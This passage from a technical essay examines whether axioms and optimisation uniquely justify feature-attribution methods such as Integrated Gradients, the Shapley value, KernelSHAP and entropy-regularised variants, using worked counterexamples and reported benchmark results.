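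In the example from $(0,0)$ to $(1, \tfrac{1}{2})$, substituting $y = 2x_2$ turns the model $x_1 x_2$ into $\tfrac{1}{2} x_1 y$ and the input into $(1,1)$, so symmetry now requires the credits $(\tfrac{1}{4}, \tfrac{1}{4})$. Under scale invariance, a change of units cannot alter the credits, so $(\tfrac{2}{5}, \tfrac{1}{10})$ is wrong in the original units too. Scale invariance would not be enough without symmetry, because it only requires the path to have the same shape for every baseline and input, and a path that always moves $x_1$ first meets that requirement.

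The Shapley value also satisfies symmetry and scale invariance. The theorem excludes it only because it is restricted to methods that use a single path, and the main argument for that restriction is computational. Sundararajan and colleagues note that, for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, following just one order takes 10,000 calls to the network, while Integrated Gradients needs 20 to 300. This is a good reason to use Integrated Gradients on large images, but not to think that its credits describe the network better.

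### Three lists that do not assume a single path

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give three more lists of conditions, each of which excludes the Shapley value for a reason other than the amount of computation it needs. One list includes proportionality, which requires each feature's credit to be proportional to its value when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. The condition comes from cost sharing, where it requires people who put money into a common pot to share the return in proportion to what they put in. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the condition seems more sensible there than for networks, and that whether it is sensible depends on the application.

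Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can divide the same change in output differently. The function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ rises from 0 to 27 as the input moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$. Integrated Gradients attributes 9 to $x_1$ and 18 to $x_2$, in proportion to their values. The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can change. Changing $x_1$ first adds $1^3 = 1$, and changing it second adds $27 - 8 = 19$, so $x_1$ gets 10 and $x_2$ gets the remaining 17.

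Proportionality has some appeal when features are parts of one quantity. Suppose a lender's model uses only an applicant's total debt, with $x_1$ for card debt and $x_2$ for loans. If the lender records the loans as two loans of 1 instead of a single loan of 2, there are three interchangeable features, and the Shapley value gives each of them 9. The attribution to card debt falls from 10 to 9 because the loans were recorded differently. Integrated Gradients gives card debt 9 either way. But the condition doesn't directly apply to features like age and income that don't add up to a meaningful total.

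Another list uses symmetric monotonicity, which compares credits per unit of change. If the slope of $F$ in $x_i$ is nowhere greater than the slope of $G$ in $x_j$, between the baseline and the input, then

$$\frac{A_i(x, x', F)}{x_i - x_i'} \le \frac{A_j(x, x', G)}{x_j - x_j'}.$$

A feature that has not changed must get zero. If the two slopes are equal everywhere, the condition applies in both directions, so the credits per unit must also be equal. Together with completeness, dummy and linearity, the condition is enough to calculate attributions without choosing a path.

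Suppose the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input is $(1,1)$, so each feature moves by one unit. For $\tfrac{1}{3}x_2^3$, dummy and completeness give $x_2$ the whole $\tfrac{1}{3}$. The slope of this function in $x_2$ is $x_2^2$, which is also the slope of $x_1 x_2^2$ in $x_1$. So $x_1$ gets $\tfrac{1}{3}$ for $x_1 x_2^2$, and $x_2$ gets the remaining $\tfrac{2}{3}$. The slope of $x_1 x_2^2$ in $x_2$ is $2x_1 x_2$, which is also the slope of $x_1^2 x_2$ in $x_1$. So $x_1$ gets $\tfrac{2}{3}$ for $x_1^2 x_2$, as it did on the straight line in the earlier example. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's proof moves one power at a time in this way to cover every product of powers. It extends the result to other smooth functions by bounding their slopes above and below by those of polynomials.

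The Shapley value satisfies the condition when $i$ and $j$ are the same feature, but not when they differ. In $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ the two slopes are always equal, but the Shapley value gives 10 per unit to $x_1$ and only 8.5 to $x_2$. Anyone who defends the Shapley value should therefore reject the comparison between different features, which is the more demanding part of the condition.

The last list directly specifies the attributions for products of powers. Each feature gets a share of the output proportional to its exponent, so for $(x_1 - x_1')^{100}(x_2 - x_2')$, $x_1$ gets 100/101 and $x_2$ gets 1/101. The Shapley value divides the output equally, because neither factor has any effect while the other is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive given the structure of the function, and find the proportional split equitable because the calculation multiplies by $x_1 - x_1'$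 a hundred times and by $x_2 - x_2'$ only once.

This argument is weaker when features can only be 0 or 1. The functions $x_1^{100} x_2$ and $x_1 x_2$ then give the same output for every possible input. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients still gives $(\tfrac{100}{101}, \tfrac{1}{101})$ for the first and $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$ for the second, because it uses the slopes at values such as 0.5 that no input has. The Shapley value gives $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$ for both.

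This list adds a continuity condition to get from products of powers to other functions. A Taylor approximation replaces a smooth function with a polynomial that matches its value and derivatives at the baseline, up to some order. The condition requires the attributions for these polynomials to approach the attribution for the function as the order grows. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assume that the approximations converge over the whole region, but this isn't true of every function they include. For the sigmoid $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, a common component of networks, the approximations around 0 converge only when $z$ is between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The theorem must therefore be restricted to cases where the approximations converge.

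| Candidates | Conditions | What excludes the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | Symmetry, affine scale invariance | It averages several paths |
| All attributions that use a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Proportionality |
| All attributions that use a baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Symmetric monotonicity |
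| All attributions that use a baseline | Linearity, shares proportional to exponents, continuity of Taylor approximations | Shares proportional to exponents |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's formal statement of the last theorem omits linearity, but their summary of the results includes it, and one needs it to add up the terms of a polynomial. The list of conditions with symmetric monotonicity covers smooth functions. For networks with kinks, one must either add non-decreasing positivity or restate symmetric monotonicity without derivatives.

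Expanding $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ shows where the two methods disagree at $(1, 2)$:

| Term | Value | IG to $x_1$ | IG to $x_2$ | Shapley to $x_1$ | Shapley to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^3$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $3x_1^2 x_2$ | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| $3x_1 x_2^2$ | 12 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| $x_2^3$ | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 27 | 9 | 18 | 10 | 17 |

They agree on any term that contains one feature and on any term whose features all have the same exponent, such as $x_1 x_2$, but differ on terms with unequal exponents. So they give the same explanation for any polynomial that never raises a feature above the first power.

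### Networks with kinks

Most of these arguments use slopes, and many networks do not have a slope everywhere. A ReLU, one of the most common components, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so it has no slope at 0. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$, has a kink wherever $x_1 = x_2$. The straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ lies entirely on this kink, so Integrated Gradients is undefined for that baseline and input. This can easily happen with images. If the baseline is black, two equally bright pixels stay equal all along the line, so a network that takes the larger of the two is always at a kink.

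Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that completeness holds for any continuous function that has slopes at almost every point. Lerma and Lucas point out that this fails even with one feature. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 even though its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions that are Lipschitz continuous, meaning there is a limit to how steeply they can change, and that have slopes at almost every point of the path itself. ReLU networks meet the first condition on any bounded region, while the example with $\max(x_1, x_2)$ fails the second.

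Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also approach the problem by smoothing the network. They replace each ReLU with a softplus function,

$$s_\alpha(z) = \frac{\ln(1 + e^{\alpha z})}{\alpha},$$

which has no kink and approaches the ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. They prove that the attributions for the smoothed network approach those for the original, provided that almost all of the straight line avoids the kinks.

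The same limit cannot define Integrated Gradients where the line follows a kink, because it can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, which breaks implementation invariance. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)) + x_2$ both compute $\max(x_1, x_2)$, since the second ReLU changes nothing before smoothing. After smoothing, the first network has slopes $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}$ on the diagonal, so the limit is $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$, as symmetry would suggest. The second has slopes $\tfrac{1}{3}$ and $\tfrac{2}{3}$, so its limit is $(\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3})$. The proviso in the theorem is therefore necessary, and the uniqueness results apply only where Integrated Gradients has a value.

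Integrated Gradients can also change abruptly near a kink. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline, it gives all the credit to $x_1$ at the input $(1, 0.99)$ and all of it to $x_2$ at $(0.99, 1)$. The Shapley value gives each feature about one half at both inputs. Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that, in networks with ReLU or max components, there may be no limit on how sharply the Integrated Gradients attribution responds to a small change in the input. There is a limit if the network's slopes change gradually.

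### Rotating a hidden layer

Apollo Research's *Interpretability* makes a different argument for the straight line, intended for the inside of a network. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted to measure how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next. Let $f$ be the list of activations in the earlier layer and $F_i$ the function that computes feature $i$ of the later one. With a baseline of zero, the credit that feature $j$ gets for feature $i$ is

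$$A_{ij} = f_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}(\alpha f)\, d\alpha.$$

A network's inputs come with natural coordinates, such as age or the brightness of a pixel, but any set of axes can describe the activation vector of a hidden layer. A good attribution should therefore still make sense if someone rotates the axes. Apollo Research makes this precise by pointing the first axis along the activation vector, so that the vector becomes $(|f|, 0, \dots, 0)$. The first component must then receive all the credit, because the others are zero. Integrated Gradients is meant to be the only method that satisfies this condition together with implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and dummy.

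The argument for choosing axes freely is stronger for some layers than for others. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating its input activations changes what it computes.

In the proof sketch, Friedman's theorem implies that any method that satisfies the four earlier conditions is an average of monotone paths. Any path other than the straight line leaves the first axis, so for some layer it gives credit to a component that should get none. According to the sketch, these credits cannot cancel in an average, because monotone paths never produce negative credits.

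The sketch starts from the version of Friedman's theorem that Lundstrom and colleagues had refuted two years before the method's paper appeared. Without non-decreasing positivity, the four conditions also allow methods that are not averages of monotone paths.

The new condition, as worded, also fails to exclude the Shapley value. Recomputing the Shapley value along the new axes gives zero credit to every component except the first, because those components are zero in both the baseline and the activation vector. Every monotone path method passes this test if a new path is allowed for the new axes. The condition can exclude any of these methods only if the path stays fixed in activation space while the axes rotate.

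With fixed curves, however, the argument about cancellation fails, because a path that is monotone along the old axes may not be monotone along the new ones. Take the activation vector $(1,1)$ and rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are

$$u = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

If $x_1$ moves before $x_2$, $w$ falls below zero and then returns to zero. For the model $uw$, $w$ gets a credit of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ on this path and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ on the path with the opposite order. Averaging over the two orders gives $w$ zero credit, as the condition requires, although neither path is straight.

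The conclusion still follows, because the condition must hold for every model. If a model's slope in $w$ is zero except close to one point, the credit for $w$ depends only on the paths' movement in the $w$ direction near that point, so this movement must cancel there. The same argument applies at every point, so all sideways movement must cancel, leaving only the movement along the straight line from the baseline to the activation vector. The Shapley value fails this test near $(\tfrac{1}{2}, 0)$ because only one of its two paths goes there. The rotation argument therefore singles out Integrated Gradients, given fixed curves and either non-decreasing positivity or a direct assumption that the method averages over paths.

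Non-decreasing positivity is more controversial inside a network than at its input. Conductance, another way to extend Integrated Gradients to hidden neurons, follows the straight line in the space of inputs and tracks the neurons' activations. These may rise and fall, so the path through the hidden layer need not be monotone. Lundstrom and colleagues conclude that non-monotone paths can be useful.

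For example, suppose an input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, two hidden neurons compute $h_1 = 4x(1 - x)$ and $h_2 = x$, and the output is $h_1 h_2$. Conductance gives the neurons $-\tfrac{2}{3}$ and $\tfrac{2}{3}$. Apollo Research's version uses the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$ in the hidden layer and gives both neurons 0. The results differ because $h_1$ is active at intermediate inputs, which conductance includes, while Apollo Research's version uses only the activations at the two ends. Both versions use a straight line, so a unique answer also requires choosing whether that line is in the input space or the hidden layer.

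The argument does not choose a baseline, as Apollo Research acknowledges. Rotations turn the axes around the baseline, so the condition works equally well for any baseline. Zero looks natural, but it is unclear whether the network's bias terms, the constants added in each layer, should also start from zero. Using the average activation over the training data causes a different problem. If a neuron's input is $-1$ or $1$ equally often, its average is 0, which a ReLU turns into 0, but the ReLU's average output is $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The credits would then not add up to the next layer's activation relative to its own average. A zero baseline can have a similar problem, since a sigmoid turns 0 into $\tfrac{1}{2}$. One reader of the post objected to completeness itself.

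*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) cites the uniqueness claim as the reason for using Integrated Gradients. The researchers look for axes along which the features of neighbouring layers interact as little as possible, then use the attributions to draw a graph of the interactions. For each pair of features, they square the attributions, average them over the data and take the square root, so that positive and negative values don't cancel. Apollo Research notes that this average no longer satisfies completeness.

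The method picked out relevant features in two small networks, one trained on modular addition and the other on images. On two language models, the features were no more interpretable than those from principal component analysis, a standard way of choosing axes. The problem is probably the axes rather than the attribution formula, but having a unique way to measure interactions still did not make the language models easier to understand.

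### Conditions that conflict

Integrated Gradients meets every condition behind Baseline Shapley except demand monotonicity. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ the whole output of 1 at $(1, 3)$. If $x_1$ rises to 4, the output rises to 3, but $x_1$ gets no credit because $x_2$ is now the smaller feature. By contrast, Baseline Shapley raises the credit for $x_1$ from $\tfrac{1}{2}$ to $\tfrac{3}{2}$.

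Only Integrated Gradients satisfies linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, scale invariance and proportionality, and it violates monotonicity, so no method can satisfy all six conditions. Economists had already shown that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think the same may be true of attributions. They doubt that there is a single best method. They suggest using the less common conditions, such as proportionality, to identify the contexts that suit Integrated Gradients, and they expect that conditions suited to other contexts may exclude it.

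## Choosing an explanation by optimisation

If no method can satisfy every attractive condition, another way to get one answer is to score each candidate and take the best. In the toy model $x_1 x_2$ from the first section, completeness and dummy allowed every attribution with $a_1 + a_2 = 6$. Minimising $a_1^2 + a_2^2$ picks out $(3, 3)$, the same answer as equal sharing, and minimising $a_1^2/2 + a_2^2/3$ picks out $(2.4, 3.6)$, the same answer as proportional sharing. Minimising $|a_1| + |a_2|$ doesn't pick out a single attribution, because every split without negative credits ties for the lowest score, 6.

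The two sums of squares avoid ties because they are strictly convex, meaning the midpoint of two different candidates always scores lower than the average of their scores. If two candidates tied for the lowest score, their midpoint would score lower than both, so neither would be the lowest. For example, $(2, 4)$ and $(4, 2)$ both score 20, while $(3, 3)$ scores 18. This argument works only if the midpoint is also a candidate. Two circuits generally have no midpoint, so the argument doesn't apply to choosing a mechanism by its sparsity or description length.

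Requiring strict convexity still leaves a choice of score, and that choice can change the explanation. Using $a_1^2 + a_2^2$ rather than $a_1^2/2 + a_2^2/3$ selects $(3, 3)$ rather than $(2.4, 3.6)$.

### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, was an early method of this kind. It generates variations of an input, runs the network on them, and fits a simple model to the outputs. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) gives a version for tables in which the simple model is linear. Its coefficients $\beta$ minimise

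$$\sum_k \pi_k \bigl(f(z_k) - \beta_0 - \beta^T z_k'\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2,$$

where $z_k$ is a variation, $z_k'$ is its simplified description, and the weight $\pi_k$ is larger for variations closer to the input. The penalty, with $\lambda > 0$, makes the problem strictly convex even when the variations can't separate two features. If two features always appear and disappear together, they get equal coefficients, since an equal split has the smallest sum of squares. The network's outputs would have fitted any other split just as well.

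Lundberg and Lee point out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that LIME's loss, weighting and penalty are heuristic choices. They looked for choices that would return the Shapley value instead. Their method, KernelSHAP, drops the penalty and fits a linear model to the value function, with this weight for each group $S$ of the $d$ features:

$$\mu(S) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d - |S|)}.$$

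The weight is infinite for the empty group and the full group, so the fit must be exact for both groups and the credits satisfy completeness. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) describes how software replaces the infinite weight with a large constant, such as a million. The result is older than LIME, since *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for Shapley values, also credits it to 1988 work by Charnes and colleagues.

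A model with an unused feature shows what the weighting does. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ with a third feature that the model ignores, baseline $(0, 0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1, 1)$. Require an exact fit at both ends, give each single feature weight 1 and each pair weight $w$. The best fit is unique for every positive $w$, and it gives the unused feature

$$a_3 = \frac{1 - w}{3(1 + w)}.$$

With three features, the Shapley weighting treats singles and pairs equally, so $w = 1$ and $a_3 = 0$. Someone following LIME in favouring variations close to the input might choose $w = 3$, because a pair is only one feature short of the full input. Then the unused feature gets $-\tfrac{1}{6}$ and the other two get $\tfrac{7}{12}$ each. Each fit is optimal under its own weighting, but only the Shapley fit satisfies dummy.

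Covert and colleagues show more generally which weightings preserve which conditions. Completeness requires the two infinite weights. Symmetry holds if a group's weight depends only on its size and the penalty treats all features alike. The dummy condition holds for the Shapley weighting and the one that yields the Banzhaf value, but not for weightings in general. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a precursor of SHAP, reports that replacing the Shapley weighting with LIME's exponential one substantially changed how credit for non-linear effects was divided in real models.

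Lundberg and Lee chose the weighting because it makes the minimisation return the Shapley value, so the minimisation gives no independent reason to accept that value. The case for it still rests on Shapley's conditions. Minimisation makes the computation easier, because each group of features the software evaluates helps to estimate every feature's credit. Like Shapley's theorem, it does not determine which value function to use.

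### Dividing the credit along a given path

Zhang and colleagues, who separate dividing the credit along a path from choosing the path, use optimisation only for the choice of path.

Their conditions for dividing the credit concern what they call a feature's trace, the slope in that feature multiplied by the speed at which it moves:

$$h_i(t) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}.$$

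They require completeness, linearity and a form of the dummy condition in which a feature gets zero credit if its trace is zero along the whole path. The credits must not depend on how fast one travels the path. A feature's credit may depend on the model only through that feature's own trace, and must vary continuously with it. They also assume separability: for any trace a feature can have, some model gives the feature that trace and gives every other feature a trace of zero.

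The function $x^2 y$ illustrates the proof. On the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, its traces are $2t^2$ for $x$ and $t^2$ for $y$. The model $\tfrac{2}{3}x^3$ has the same trace for $x$ and a zero trace for $y$. For that model, dummy gives $y$ no credit, so completeness gives $x$ the whole $\tfrac{2}{3}$. A feature's credit depends only on its trace, so $x$ also gets $\tfrac{2}{3}$ for $x^2 y$. The same argument with the model $\tfrac{1}{3}y^3$ gives $y$ a credit of $\tfrac{1}{3}$. For a general model and path, the same steps show that each feature's credit is the integral of its trace, which is the path-method formula.

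The steps use only completeness, dummy, separability and the requirement that credit depend on the trace. Linearity, continuity and independence of speed then follow from the formula. The theorem is about as convincing as the trace requirement, because someone who accepts that credit depends only on slope times speed has already accepted most of the formula. Zhang and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that a rule would be using outside information if it changed a feature's credit while the feature's contributions along the path stayed the same.

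Separability can fail if a path crosses itself, because a smooth model has only one set of slopes at the crossing, even though the path goes through it more than once. The formula still gives an answer on such a path, but the theorem doesn't exclude other answers.

### Choosing the path by least action

To choose the path, Zhang and colleagues replace the single baseline with a reference distribution, such as random noise. They consider flows that carry this distribution to the distribution of the data. A flow assigns a velocity $v_t(x)$ to every point $x$ at every time $t$, and its action is the average squared speed:

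$$\mathcal{A} = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_t(x_t) \rVert^2 \, dt.$$

One method chooses the flow with the least action, traces it back from the input to its starting reference point, and adds up credit along that path.

For one point with a fixed start and end, the problem is strictly convex, and the best route is a straight line at constant speed. Travelling 4 units in one unit of time at constant speed gives an average squared speed of $4^2 = 16$. Covering 1 unit in the first half of the time and 3 in the second requires speeds of 2 and 6, which raises the average to $(4 + 36)/2 = 20$. So the ideal trajectories are all straight, and the remaining problem is to match each input with a reference point so that the average squared distance is as small as possible.

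Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ideal attribution is Integrated Gradients with the matched reference point as the baseline. The optimisation chooses a separate baseline for each input but keeps the path that Integrated Gradients already uses. Strict convexity doesn't guarantee a unique matching. If the reference consists of the points $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ and the data of $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, all four distances between reference and data points are equal, so the two possible matchings tie. Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that both distributions are spread out smoothly and that the best plan is unique.

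The baseline now depends on the reference distribution. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution centred at $(0, 0)$, with variance 1 in each feature and no correlation, usually written $N(0, I)$. Let the reference have the same shape and a different centre $m$. The least-action flow then shifts every point by the same amount, so the baseline for an input $x$ is $x + m$. For $x^2 y$ at $(1, 1)$, the earlier baseline results give the credits:

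| Centre of the reference | Matched baseline | Credit to $x$ | Credit to $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $(0, -1)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $(-1, -1)$ | $(0, 0)$ | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 |

Each row gives the unique answer for its reference. The last row is the most awkward, because its reference, a standard normal distribution, is the first that Zhang and colleagues suggest. If the data already have that distribution, nothing needs to move, and every feature of every input gets zero credit.

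Squared distance is a further choice, and it depends on the features' units. Suppose the reference is clustered tightly around $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$, and the data around $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The best matching pairs the input $(2, 0)$ with $(2, 1)$, so only the second feature changes and it gets all the credit. Recording the second feature in units a tenth of the size puts the reference clusters at $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 10)$ and the data at $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$. The best matching now pairs $(2, 0)$ with $(0, 0)$, and the first feature gets all the credit. The method can therefore violate affine scale invariance, which helped to single out Integrated Gradients.

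The flow has the advantage of not depending on the network under study. Every model gets the same path for a given input, so linearity holds, whereas it fails for Salek and Enguehard's shortest paths. Zhang and colleagues claim only that least action gives a well-defined path once someone has specified the reference distribution and the measure of distance, not that it is always the best principle.

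### What the learned flow does

Nobody can compute the ideal flow for photographs, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it with Rectified Flow, a way of training generative models. It pairs reference points with data points at random and trains a second network to predict the velocity along the straight lines between them. A step called Reflow then retrains that network on pairs it has produced, which tends to straighten the trajectories but doesn't guarantee the least-action matching.

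In a ten-dimensional test with normal distributions, where the exact solution is known, the first flow's action was 22% above the minimum. One round of Reflow reduced the excess to 0.2%. Photographs have no exact solution to compare with, so the researchers trained flows from three random seeds and compared the resulting attributions. Reflow raised the average rank correlation between seeds from 0.66 to 0.88, but two people who follow the same recipe can still get different rankings. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the error in an attribution is at most proportional to the error in the flow, but this bounds the error for photographs only if we know how far the flow is from the ideal one.

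The main image tests used the flow before Reflow, so the better stability figures don't apply to them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the flow's deletion score was 0.456 when deleted pixels were replaced with zeros, compared with 0.670 for ordinary Integrated Gradients and 0.444 for a path from a diffusion model (lower is better). The standard deviations were all above 0.9. On photographs of faces, the scores were 0.184, 0.188 and 0.175 in the same order, with standard deviations of about 0.3. These results give little reason to prefer any of the three methods.

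A smaller comparison separates the effect of the baseline from that of the path. It runs Integrated Gradients a second time, starting from the reference point that the learned flow found:

| Attribution | Deletion, black | Deletion, blurred | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, original baseline | 0.183 | 0.387 | 0.418 |
| Learned path | 0.180 | 0.313 | 0.430 |
| Integrated Gradients, learned baseline | 0.173 | 0.301 | 0.429 |

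Higher insertion scores are better. The straight line did slightly better than the learned path on both deletion tests and almost as well on insertion, so the improvement over the original method seems to come from the baseline. The theory predicts this, since the ideal path is straight.

Zhang and colleagues also note that they can't guarantee that the intermediate images are realistic, and that their method is slower than Integrated Gradients. They add that if the generative model has learned a spurious correlation, the attribution may mix the generator's biases with the classifier's behaviour. Someone auditing a classifier would therefore have to audit the generator as well.

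### Maximum-entropy weights

Zhang and colleagues conclude that dividing credit along a path needs no further heuristics. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight-line path but change how credit is divided along it. They do so because a network's slopes can fluctuate so much that an imperceptible change to a photograph alters its attribution while the prediction stays the same.

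At each point on the path, their method divides the small change in output $df$ among the features by weights that are never negative and add up to 1:

$$a_i = \int w_i \, df.$$

They want these weights to be as even as possible while still favouring features with steep slopes. So they maximise the entropy $-\sum_i w_i \ln w_i$, a measure of evenness, subject to

$$\sum_i w_i\, g_i^2 \ge \gamma,$$

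where $g_i$ is the slope in feature $i$ and $\gamma$ is a threshold. Maximising entropy is the same as minimising its negative, which is strictly convex. The midpoint of two permitted sets of weights is also permitted, so there can't be two best sets. When $\gamma$ lies between the average and the largest squared slope, the solution is

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

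with a temperature $\tau$ that depends on $\gamma$. A threshold below the average has no effect and leaves the weights equal, and no weights can meet a threshold above the largest squared slope.

In practice, Myana and colleagues set the temperature directly and use the same value all along the path. The weights are still unique, because for a fixed $\tau$ only one set of weights maximises $\sum_i w_i g_i^2$ plus $\tau$ times the entropy. A low temperature gives nearly all the weight to the feature with the steepest slope, while a high temperature gives all features nearly equal weight, whatever the network does.

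Myana and colleagues chose their recommended temperature, 3, by trying values between 0.001 and 1,000. Scores for fidelity and overlap with marked objects were highest near 3. They also tried a temperature that falls steadily along the path. Their uniqueness result permits this equally well, but it gave worse deletion scores on all six networks. The method still needs a baseline. Replacing a black baseline with normally distributed noise cut one measure of overlap by three quarters on one network and barely changed it on another.

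On ImageNet photographs, the method beat the strongest competing method by an average of 0.44% on insertion, deletion and a related test, and by 28% on overlap with marked objects. The competing methods included Integrated Gradients, its blurred and guided versions, and IDGI, which weights each step by the squared slopes. Under small random changes to the photograph, the new method's attributions were on average about 55 times more stable than those of the next best method.

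That last figure should be read with care, because two of the three stability measures record the absolute change in the attribution, which is small for a method that gives every pixel only a little credit. The third divides by the size of the attribution, and on that measure the lead over the next best method ranged from 1.4 to 13 times. A method that gave every pixel an equal share would also be very stable. Myana and colleagues prove that their bound on the change in the weights is inversely proportional to the temperature, so raising the temperature improves stability partly by making the weights respond less to the network. They acknowledge that lower noise and higher stability don't guarantee faithfulness.

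### Credit for a feature the model ignores

The exponential of zero is 1, so a feature with no slope still gets a positive weight. Take $f = x_1$ with a second feature that the model ignores. The slopes are 1 and 0 everywhere, and at temperature 3 the unused feature's weight is

$$w_2 = \frac{e^0}{e^{1/3} + e^0} \approx \frac{1}{1.396 + 1} \approx 0.42.$$

So $x_2$ gets about 42% of the change in output, whatever the baseline and input. The credits add up correctly, but the dummy condition fails. If the same model had 10,000 features, the 9,999 unused ones would share more than 99.9% of the credit.

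The feature that the model uses still ranks first, with about 1.4 times the credit of each unused one. The fidelity tests depend only on this ranking, so they can't detect the problem. The unused feature's share also depends on the scale of the output. For $f = 10x_1$, the squared slope is 100 instead of 1, and that share falls from 42% to almost nothing. Linearity would require every credit to grow tenfold.

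Myana and colleagues never discuss dummy. The closest they come is a test in the appendix on synthetic pictures of birds, which penalises an attribution for marking a body part as important if removing that part barely changes the output. The method scored best on all three networks, between 0.87 and 0.98 out of 1. But a part counts as important only if its credit exceeds a threshold, which the test sets somewhere between 1% and 50% of the total. Parts that the network ignores can therefore get credit below the threshold without lowering the score.

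In the appendix, Myana and colleagues also try a variant that multiplies each weight by the sign of the slope. The unused feature in $f = x_1$ has zero slope, so it would get nothing and dummy would hold. But $x_1$ would still get only 58% of the change, so completeness would fail instead. They test the variant for a different reason, to see whether the sign of the slope carries useful information. Its explanations overlapped more with marked objects than the original's on two of the three measures, but did worse on every test of fidelity and stability, and they keep the original as the default.

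The method doesn't multiply a slope by the feature's distance from the baseline, so it can give credit to the black pixels of the killer whale in the section on baselines, even when the baseline is black. One could defend the unusual weights on this ground, but IDGI has the same advantage and gives no credit to an unused feature.

The appeal to entropy is also weaker than it looks. Myana and colleagues describe the most even weights as maximally unbiased, citing the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who used entropy to choose probabilities when information is incomplete. But here the slopes are known exactly, so uncertainty can't justify giving $x_2$ a share when its slope is zero.

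### Where the choices went

In each of these methods, the answer is unique only after somebody has made a choice that the optimisation doesn't make:

| Method | What someone still has to choose | Main support for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Loss, weighting and penalty | Heuristics |
| KernelSHAP | Value function | A view of what it means for a feature to be missing |
| Transport-geodesic attribution | Reference distribution, measure of distance and, in practice, a trained generator | A view of what counts as absence |
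| Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients | Baseline, path and temperature | Convention and benchmark scores |

Replacing one choice with another can still help if the new one is easier to defend or check. A lender could publish one reference distribution in advance, as with the comparison groups for credit refusals. Publishing a temperature in advance would also limit manipulation, but it wouldn't justify setting the temperature to 3. That value comes from tests on image classifiers, and a credit model's squared slopes could be thousands of times larger or smaller.

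## Whether a unique attribution is a correct one

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value each follow from a list of plausible conditions. But those conditions rule out other properties that people have good reasons to want, and the resulting attributions can be wrong about what a network does.

### Rankings that do not depend on the baseline

Someone with no particular baseline in mind would like the features to keep the same ranking whichever baseline the analyst picks. Jia, Saowakon and colleagues (2023), in *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, turn this wish into a condition called baseline invariance. It compares only baselines with the same output, and it constrains only the order of the credits. If $F(x') = F(x'')$, then for any two features $i$ and $j$,

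$$A_i(x, x', F) < A_j(x, x', F) \iff A_i(x, x'', F) < A_j(x, x'', F).$$

They prove that no attribution can satisfy this condition together with dummy, additivity and completeness.

The proof needs only the linear model $F = x_1 - x_2$ at the input $(1, 0)$, where the output is 1. The output is 0 at both $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$, so baseline invariance applies to these two baselines. Because the model is a sum of one-feature terms, the other three conditions allow only one attribution for each baseline:

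| Baseline | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(-1, -1)$ | 2 | $-1$ |
| $(1, 1)$ | 0 | 1 |

The ranking reverses, which baseline invariance forbids.

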